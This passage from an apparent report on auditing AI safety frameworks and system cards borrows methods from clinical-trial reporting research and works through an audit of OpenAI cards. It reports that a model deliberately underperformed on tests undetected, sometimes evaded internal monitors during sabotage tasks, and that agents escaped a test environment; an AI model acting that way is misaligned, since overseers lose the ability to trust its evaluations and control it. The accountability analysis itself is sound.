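These counts depend partly on how finely the team divided the outcomes. Based on its reading of CONSORT, it counted each measurement time point as a separate outcome. It therefore found 21 undeclared secondary outcomes in one *BMJ* trial, whose investigators complained that this exaggerated the problem. An auditor who splits one commitment into many items will hear the same complaint.

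### The journals' responses

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The *BMJ* and *Annals* published all seven of theirs online, and *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. *JAMA* and *NEJM* published none. Only one trial received a formal correction to its outcomes.

Editors at *NEJM* and *JAMA* replied that they didn't have space for every planned outcome. That is hard to accept, because the average article reported more than five unplanned ones. The *NEJM* editors also pointed out that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and registry, but this takes several hours. Editors at *Annals* objected that early registry entries are often vague or out of date, and preferred to rely on protocols. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders couldn't repeat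 the editors' check.

Investigators also raised objections, which Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe in a companion paper. Some cited protocols that the public couldn't see. Others argued that they had settled on their outcomes before they knew which patients had received which treatment. This is a better argument, because investigators who haven't seen the results can't easily choose outcomes that make the treatment look good. But CONSORT still requires them to declare the change, and for one trial the team found three conflicting sets of outcomes from the same period.

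An AI company could answer an auditor by citing an internal policy that differed from the published one. The auditor should score the system card only against texts that were public at the time, because a company with several versions to choose from could pick one that it had followed.

Goldacre and colleagues published every coding sheet so that investigators and editors could look for mistakes. The team acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies and rejected nine that NEJM alleged. The team judged complaints about its own work, but readers can check those judgements too.

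### Declared changes

If an article openly stated that investigators had changed an outcome, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, without judging their reason. *Annals* editors nevertheless wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and accused the team of treating every change to a trial as bad science.

Auditors of AI companies should adopt part of this rule. A company that announces a change hasn't hidden it, so the auditor shouldn't describe the old commitment as secretly broken. But the announcement doesn't restore what the public has lost. In 2026 Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a model at the "high" risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta deserves credit for stating this clearly, but it greatly loosened the commitment. If declaring a change were enough, a company could escape any promise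 by announcing its deletion the day before a release. The auditor should therefore record whether the company declared the change, and publish the score under the earlier text either way.

### How often companies announce their changes

To find out how many changes companies declare, Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files), along with each developer's own account of its revisions. Seven developers had at least two versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, including commitments that appeared only in the later version.

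Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each commitment, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force wasn't.

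Zhu then considered what a reader would learn from the company's account alone. A change was "announced" if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was "silent". The silent revision rate has two forms:

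$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

The eight revisions with an account contained 392 material changes ($M$), of which 118 were silent ($S$) and 134 were partially announced by the company ($P$). The strict rate, $(S+P)/M$, was therefore 252 out of 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate, $S/M$, was 30%.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
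|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
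| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions are xAI's. Zhu found no account of any of them, so the overall rates exclude them and make the industry look better than it should. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise those rates to 71% and 43%.

The rates also depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted framework sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

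### Do companies hide the changes that weaken their frameworks?

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted changes that partly strengthened and partly weakened a commitment as weakenings, but the figure is still 70% without them.

The 75% doesn't include 173 commitments that companies added. When these are counted, the share of material changes that loosened something falls from 75% to just under half. This doesn't show that the frameworks became stronger overall, because a new commitment may be trivial.

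Companies were also less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it fully announced eight of ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned loosened commitments about as often as tightened ones, but they were less likely to say which way the loosened ones had moved. The result therefore depends on the line between "announced" and "partially announced", where Zhu's coders disagreed most. There is stronger evidence that companies leave many changes out of their accounts than that they favour flattering ones.

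Zhu does not infer a motive. The people who write changelogs may describe the new policies they worked on and forget the sentences those policies replaced.

### Changelogs and redlines

Itemised changelogs had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for narrative accounts such as blog posts. With only eight revisions, this difference could easily be chance. The number of separate items in an account seemed to matter more than its length, although that comparison has the same weakness. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company had loosened its commitment to pause, but it omitted that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework likewise omitted that the company had dropped a commitment to keep enabling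 external research and government access.

A redline, which marks every edit in the text, avoids such omissions. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu defined the silent rate of redlined revisions as zero and tested this on the change from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, two of which would otherwise have been silent on the strict reading. But a redline gives trivial and important edits the same emphasis, and for two of the five changes Anthropic never stated whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

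SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification for the change, within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a general description, but Zhu argues that it should have to list each material change and its direction.

The strict rate of silence was 60% for the three revisions made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five made after. These figures give no sign that silence became less common, but they don't show that the law failed, because the two groups of revisions come mostly from different companies, some of which aren't American.

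Zhu also had no comparable figures from another industry, so readers can't tell whether 64% is unusually high. Only an English summary of Naver's 2024 framework survives, which makes some old commitments look new. The lack of a second human coder also matters because the models that helped with the coding were all versions of Claude, and Anthropic's revisions are among those the study judges. Zhu released the files and coding sheets, so critics can recheck any change.

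### One report under two versions

Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research shows how a revision can change the way an auditor codes a system card. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the company dropped the "2x", replaced the dates with "historical rates" and kept only "has been used". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) said the company had "sharpened" its definitions but didn't mention these edits. Version 3.1 kept the new wording.

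Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, while version 3.0 was in force. In its framework report on the model, Google quotes the new threshold and says the model hasn't reached it. The evidence is the model's score on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The score was well below Google's alert threshold, so the company concluded that the model couldn't yet speed up AI progress substantially. Google doesn't estimate how fast AI was progressing or compare that rate with any earlier period.

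Both versions call for evaluations of how close a model is to a critical level. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises this requirement in the older version. An auditor can therefore use the same item for both versions: "Does the report assess the model against the acceleration threshold?"

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
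|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that can speed up AI progress, or already have | Those that already have |
| Size of the speed-up | Substantial, with doubling as an example | Substantial |
| Baseline | 2020–2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Code for Gemini 3 Pro | Partly reported | Reported |
| Strict reading | Not met | Met |
| Lenient reading | Met | Met |

Under version 2.0, the coder would look for a comparison with 2020–2024 and find none. A more generous coder might reason that such low scores rule out a doubling anyway, and choose "reported". The auditor should decide between these readings in the codebook beforehand. Neither code is evidence that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the old threshold, which its scores make unlikely.

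The lost "2x" may be the least important of the three edits, though it has received the most attention. Zhu's own codebook treats anything after "e.g." as an illustration, and changes to illustrations as immaterial unless they alter the rule. The loss of "can" matters more. A newly trained model that could greatly accelerate research, but that no one had yet used to do so, would have reached the threshold in version 2.0 but not the one in version 3.0.

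The same report contains a change that could mislead readers more. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a DNA-cloning test and about the same on a virology test, yet Google reports that it didn't reach the alert threshold "under the updated FSF". Google says the new method is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards in place. This would pass as a declared change because Google disclosed the update. But Google doesn't state whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold, so readers can't tell whether the result reflects lower risk or a changed threshold.

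### Rules for choosing and saving versions

An auditor should save each version of a framework on the day it appears, along with the date, the source and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes with any edit. Version numbers aren't enough, because Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the label. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta changed the scope of version 1.1 so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could have held Meta to different promises.

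A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the auditor saved it, but not when the company published it. A copy in the Internet Archive can help date the publication. The auditor should also compare the wording before reporting a revision, since Microsoft once replaced a file just to fix garbled text. Auditors should save every version because companies can withdraw old ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can't check its changelog against them. Auditors should also save company announcements, which can change after publication. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a section on version 3.1 of its framework to a post from September 2025.

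The main score should use the version of the framework in force on the day the model was released. Goldacre and colleagues used the plan from before each trial began. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be the framework in force when training started, but outsiders rarely know that date. The date on the system card is a poor substitute because it can be later than the release. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the same day as a new version of the company's framework, but the model had been available since July. The auditor should therefore use the February version and note beside the score that xAI had labelled it a draft.

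The auditor should then score the card again under the previous version of the framework. Sometimes that version is almost as new as the current one, as when Anthropic published version 3.4 of its policy six weeks after version 3.3. If a company has revised its framework several times since releasing its last major model, it is better to use the version in force at that release. Otherwise the company could greatly loosen its framework through several small revisions, and each comparison would show very little change.

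| Earlier text | Text at release | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Kept |
| Not met | Met, or commitment removed | Loosened before release, with or without notice |
| Met | Not met | Missed a stricter promise |
| Not met | Not met | Missed under both |
| No such commitment | Met or not met | New promise, kept or missed |

The last row gives companies credit for additions. In version 3.1, for example, Google introduced "tracked" levels for less extreme risks. The table of contents of its Gemini 4 Argon report lists a separate assessment against the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a level with no counterpart in version 3.0.

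For the company that dropped or loosened six of its 20 commitments, the auditor would report 100% compliance with the version in force at release and 70% with the earlier one. If the company had announced four of the six changes, the auditor would list the other two as unannounced. The auditor should also state that none of the six changes breaches the framework in force at release.

System cards need the same treatment. OpenAI dated its later changes to the Astra card, but Google DeepMind lists just one "published or updated" date for each model card. Its list gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than two months after the first card appeared. In one revision of that card, Google DeepMind renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the "Preview" name to the May version. Someone who matched the old and new cards by name would have compared results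 for two different models.

An auditor who codes the card on release day and again after 30 days should also save both copies and compare them. If a result appears only in the later copy, it counts from the day the company added it, or from the day the auditor first found it if the company gives no date.

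## A worked audit of three OpenAI system cards

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Over the next 14 weeks it issued system cards for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 (26 June), the full release of GPT-5.6 (9 July) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September). All three cards were issued under the same framework, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between versions. The cards are also the subject of a public accusation that OpenAI broke California's SB 53. The coding here illustrates the method on a real dispute and is not a legal finding.

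### The allegation and OpenAI's reply

On 14 September, Forlini reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In Forlini's account, OpenAI's framework commits the company to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign the model a tier from one to three in each. None of the three cards mentioned the tiers, and OpenAI hadn't published tiers for these models anywhere else.

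The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The gap stood out because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face only two months earlier. The Midas Project's founder said that the law lets companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

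OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and developing safeguards, and shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated its position from May that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, while the Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. In these statements, OpenAI did not name a document where a reader could find the tiers.

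### Did OpenAI promise to publish tiers?

Three passages in the Governance Framework bear on this, and they promise different things.

| Part of the framework | What OpenAI says it does | Can a reader check it in the card? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | No, because OpenAI decides when this applies |
| Risk acceptance | Reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No, because the review is internal |
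| Model reporting | Publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting at launch | Yes |

OpenAI therefore promised to use tiers, with a qualification, and to publish details of its assessments. It never explicitly promised to publish a model's tier. It also couldn't have given a tier in all four categories, because the framework defines none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing beforehand. Forlini's description of the framework is firmer than the framework itself on all these points.

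The Midas Project still has a reasonable argument. If OpenAI assesses a model by assigning it a tier, the tier is the result of the assessment, and it would be odd to publish the details without it. The framework also says that OpenAI documents the results in a report for each model, and that this is what SB 53 calls a transparency report. Such a report must summarise the results of the risk assessments, so any tier OpenAI assigned seems to belong in it.

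However, "details" is a loose word, and OpenAI can argue that test scores, descriptions of abilities and Preparedness ratings are all details of its assessments. It can also argue that the law requires results but doesn't require them to be expressed as tiers.

I find the Midas Project's reading a little more natural for loss of control, where OpenAI says it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm, and the Preparedness Framework contains no substitute. For cyber and biological risks, OpenAI's reading seems at least as good. Since both readings are defensible, the final code for the tier items should be "undecidable". An auditor would publish the rates below beside that code to show the result if OpenAI were required to give readers a tier.

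### Twelve items

Each item applies the same question to one risk category in one release: "Does the card, or another public document released with the model, give the model's tier for this risk?" Four categories and three releases make 12 items.

A proper audit would have two people search each card from beginning to end. This rougher example relies on Forlini for the claim that tiers are absent and takes the Preparedness ratings from the cards' opening sections.

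OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and places them below High in AI self-improvement. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats those ratings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a cybersecurity rating of Critical.

These ratings are nearly equivalent to tiers. For both cyber and CBRN risks, the Governance Framework's descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so a reader could translate "High" as Tier 2 and "Critical" as Tier 3. The translation is less complete for CBRN because the Preparedness rating leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, though the descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 don't mention those either.

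A rating that the reader has to translate fits the code "partly reported", which counts only on the lenient reading.

| | GPT-5.6 preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Partly reported (High) | Partly reported (High) | Partly reported (Critical) |
| CBRN | Partly reported (High) | Partly reported (High) | Partly reported (assumed) |
| Harmful manipulation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
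| Loss of control | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The strict count is 0 of 12 and the lenient count is 6 of 12. One of the six, the item for biology and chemistry, is an assumption. The Astra card's overview gives no rating for them, but Forlini reports that OpenAI evaluated Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which covers both. Without it, the lenient count falls to 5 of 12, or 42%.

The harmful manipulation row is unfair to OpenAI. A company can't report a tier that doesn't exist, so a sensible codebook would classify those three items as "not applicable", leaving nine to score. The strict rate would still be zero, but the lenient rate would rise from 50% to 67%.

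### Evidence about loss of control without a verdict

OpenAI could ask for partial credit on loss of control too. Its framework lists self-improvement among the sources of that risk, and both GPT-5.6 cards rate the models on it. Counting those two ratings would bring the lenient total to 8 of 12. I wouldn't count them, though another auditor could. The loss of control tiers also depend on whether a model can deceive people and evade monitoring, and a self-improvement rating covers neither.

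The cards do contain a good deal of evidence on the subject, some of it unflattering. The GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when working as coding agents, though the rates were low. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But Astra was harder to monitor. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

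A reader could make a case for either Tier 1 or Tier 2 from the Astra results. Tier 1 describes a model that deceives only "in narrow, highly prompted scenarios", and OpenAI's tests did instruct Astra to evade its monitors. Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought. Astra succeeded in more than one kind of test, but only sometimes in the sabotage tasks. The tiers also depend on how well the model performs long, complex work. Only OpenAI can say which tier it chose, if any.

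This is why the missing tier matters more here than for cyber, where "Critical" already tells the reader nearly everything that "Tier 3" would.

### Calculating the intervals

With so few items, an auditor might want to show how uncertain the rates are. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small counts. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

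$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 0 of 12, the lower limit is zero and the upper one simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 3.84/15.84, or 24%. For 6 of 12, the formula gives 0.50 ± 0.246, or 25% to 75%. The simpler textbook interval would have zero width for 0 of 12, which would greatly overstate the certainty of the estimate.

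| Items counted | Strict rate (95% interval) | Lenient rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0% (0–24%) | 50% (25–75%) |
| Nine, without harmful manipulation | 0% (0–30%) | 67% (35–88%) |

If the assumed rating for Astra turned out to be missing, the lenient interval for all 12 items would be 19% to 68%.

All of these intervals are too narrow because the formula treats the items as independent. The preview and full-release cards for GPT-5.6 cover the same three models and share much of their text, and OpenAI published them 13 days apart. A coder who has read the first learns very little from the second. Even the Astra card follows the same reporting practice. A single decision by OpenAI to rate its models under the Preparedness Framework could account for every code in the table.

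Survey statisticians adjust for this by estimating an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items in each related group and $\rho$ is how similar the items within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the table of codes, each risk category is a group of three items with the same code, so $m$ is 3. If we set $\rho$ to 1, the effective sample falls from 12 items to four, and the strict interval widens to 0–49% and the lenient one to 15–85%. If one decision explains all 12 codes, the effective sample is a single item and the strict interval is 0–79%.

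The auditor has counted every tier in these three cards, so that count has no sampling error. An interval makes sense for a broader question, such as how often OpenAI's cards in general would satisfy these items, but three cards from one summer are a poor sample for that. No interval includes the uncertainty about how to read the promise. Moving from the strict to the lenient reading changes the rate by 50 percentage points, which is more than most of the statistical uncertainty in the table.

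### Promises that OpenAI kept

An audit that covered only missing tiers would give a one-sided picture of the cards. The Governance Framework also says that models are evaluated before deployment, and that OpenAI assesses both a model's abilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards. These statements, together with the promise to publish details at launch, add at least three items to check for each release.

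| Item | GPT-5.6 preview and GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Does the card report evaluations from before deployment? | Reported: results appeared with each release | Reported: results appeared with the release |
| Does it say what the cyber assessment found? | Reported: Sol and Terra could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but couldn't complete an attack on hardened targets by themselves | Reported: with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
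| Does it say how OpenAI tested the safeguards? | Reported: more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, plus human and outside testers | Reported: internal and outside jailbreak tests, and attacks that hid instructions in third-party content |

All nine codes are "reported" on either reading. The cards sometimes report more than these items require. For example, OpenAI reports that the success rate of the model's defences against the hidden-instruction attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

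Adding these nine items to the nine tier items raises the strict rate from 0% to 50% and the lenient rate from 67% to 83%. The increase comes from the mix of questions, not from a change in OpenAI's reporting, so reporting the two groups separately is more informative. The strict rate is nine of nine for evaluations and safeguards and zero of nine for tiers.

The framework's statement about outside experts doesn't belong in either group, because OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek their input. OpenAI did let SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biological prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best performers refuse more than 90%. The comparison is loose, because the best performers combine the model's own refusals with system-level safeguards. Still, the result is a reason for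 caution about the safeguards item, which a card can satisfy by describing the testing, however well the safeguards performed.

### After the allegation

OpenAI updated the Astra card on 22 and 29 September, but the change log lists no added tiers, so rechecking the card near the 30-day mark wouldn't have changed the codes.

Other releases could extend the sample. In August, OpenAI published a separate card for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, again with High ratings for cyber and for biological and chemical risk. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Their card is the natural one to code next because OpenAI had two months to respond to the criticism before releasing them.

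At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The investigation concerns OpenAI's testing, and the state's public announcements show no action over the missing tiers. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, also said that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

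California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The state's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That doesn't rule out an argument based on SB 53, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

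California's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while training and experimenting with models, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of the incidents the company knows about. No court has yet tested these allegations. CyberScoop, which published the report, had asked OpenAI for comment.

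If the figure of 80 is right, it is much more alarming than a missing tier, and coding the system cards could not have revealed it. The Governance Framework promises that OpenAI will publish details of its assessments at launch, but not how many times its experimental agents escaped. The state, which has the power to subpoena OpenAI, got the figure by asking the company directly.

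## Do public audits and legal duties improve reporting?

OpenAI updated the Astra card twice after the Midas Project's complaint without adding the missing tiers. One company's response over a few weeks is poor evidence on whether public criticism changes what companies report. Medicine has tried to improve reporting for much longer. Journals have endorsed reporting guidelines, editors and outsiders have checked articles against them, and the US government has threatened to fine trial sponsors who don't publish their results. Researchers have studied all three approaches, but some much more rigorously than others.

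### Endorsing a standard

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review of 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials, conducted for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. Their articles were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61), but were no better at describing the treatments.

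None of the 50 evaluations used a randomised design, so journals that endorse CONSORT may have had stricter editors or more careful authors to begin with. Endorsement could also mean as little as a sentence in the instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether editors checked for compliance. Three of the five authors help to run CONSORT, but to their credit they conclude only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting.

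Signing a public pledge doesn't guarantee that an AI company will publish safety reports. xAI signed the Seoul commitments and still launched Grok 4 without a system card.

### Checking a report before publication

The best evidence for checking comes from a small randomised trial at the journal *BMJ Open*. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) used 24 manuscripts describing clinical trials. For 12 of them, a PhD student who knew the CONSORT reporting guideline well checked eight important items and, through the editor, sent the authors a list of what was missing. The other 12 had only ordinary peer review. Two assessors who didn't know which manuscripts had received the extra check then scored how complete the reporting was.

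*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger randomised trials of a cheaper intervention. Editorial offices emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to check that the manuscript covered each. One trial used articles from seven journals, and the other used trial protocols.

| | Manuscripts analysed | Items reported, with the intervention | Items reported, usual review | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
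|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert check (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted for starting scores |
| Reminder, trial articles (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 69% | 67% | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Reminder, trial protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 46% | 46% | 1 (−5 to 6) |

The expert check seems to have worked, while the reminders made no clear difference. This is probably because the student found each omission and asked for the missing text, whereas busy reviewers who got the reminder had to do that work themselves. The expert check's benefit is uncertain, though, because editors rejected six of the 24 manuscripts and Blanco and colleagues had to assign those six a final score. Leaving them out raises the gain to 22 points, and assuming the worst about them reduces it to almost nothing.

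Other attempts have had mixed results. Blanco and colleagues report that an online writing tool for authors improved reporting moderately and an extra review by a statistician improved it slightly, but that a randomised trial that asked authors to submit a completed checklist found no clear benefit. A trial of WebCONSORT, an online tool for authors revising their manuscripts, also found no clear benefit. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes this trial as the largest of its kind, but its result was less precise than planned because the researchers had to exclude some wrongly registered studies.

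The student's checks took an average of only 87 minutes each, but the editor's role is harder to copy. Authors who ignored the requests risked rejection, whereas an AI company needs nobody's permission to publish a system card. Outside audits also usually come after publication, when there is less reason to change anything. The COMPare team's letters about 58 published trials led to one formal correction to a trial's outcomes. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is closer to what the student did, because METR asked specific questions and Anthropic revised parts of the report in response.

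### Naming those who haven't reported

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay. For a decade it was unclear which trials the law covered, until a new rule settled the definitions. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

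DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and on time or late for 63.8%. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Postings rose sharply as each deadline approached, which suggests that sponsors weren't ignoring the law altogether.

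The same team at the Bennett Institute runs *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker that names the sponsor of each overdue trial, counts the days it is late and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The tracker began in February 2018, yet the share of trials reported on time stopped rising that July.

The share of due trials with no results was 36% in September 2019. In May 2026, TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) put it at 21.5%, citing a widely used independent tracker. But this share can fall even if sponsors are no more punctual, because older trials have had more years to report late. The FDA's estimate was 29.6%, which would mean much less progress. It's also impossible to say how much the tracker contributed, because there is no comparison group of untracked sponsors. DeVito and colleagues wrote only that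 public audits "may help" until regulators enforce the law.

An audit can also improve reporting by putting pressure on the regulator. Bruckner (2026), *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, gives a European example, written by the founder of the campaign group TranspariMED. In May the group publicised an academic study showing that half of all trials of medicines were violating a new transparency law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency in June, and in July the agency announced measures to improve reporting. The study plausibly led to these measures, though the sequence doesn't prove it, and the Midas Project's complaints could work the same way in California.

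### Legal duties, warnings and fines

The US law looks very effective in two before-and-after comparisons. Among trials supporting the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs, sponsors posted results for 10 of 101 from before the law and all 41 from after it (*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*). Among trials of high-risk heart devices, they posted results for 7 of 48 from before the law and 98 of 117 from after it (*Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*).

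The comparisons probably exaggerate the law's effect. The registry had no section for results until 2008, so some of the increase was inevitable. The sponsors also wanted FDA approval for their products, which gave them an unusually strong reason to obey the law. Across all the trials the law covered, compliance was far lower.

Posted trial results don't always match the published article, either. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the two for late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials (*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*).

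Individual warnings have a better record. The FDA first sends a sponsor a private letter, called a pre-notice, that gives it 30 days to respond. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) examines every pre-notice from 2013 to April 2021, obtained through freedom of information requests. More than 90% of the 57 pre-notices about missing results had led to a posting by August 2021, and the median response took about three weeks. All three sponsors that had also received a formal public notice posted results within a month of it. *Analyzing delays and enforcement challenges in FDA clinical trial reporting oversight*, by UAEM, a group that campaigns for enforcement, also found that formal notices brought faster responses.

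The sponsors had already missed a legal deadline, yet they responded three weeks after the FDA warned them. This is hard to explain as coincidence, although there was no control group and the FDA chose whom to warn.

The FDA has used this power sparingly. It had sent 232 pre-notices by April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, while thousands of trials were overdue. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices and no fines by the summer. In October the agency sent notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Medicine therefore offers some evidence that a regulator's threat to fine a named sponsor works, but no evidence about actual fines under this law, because the FDA doesn't seem to have imposed any.

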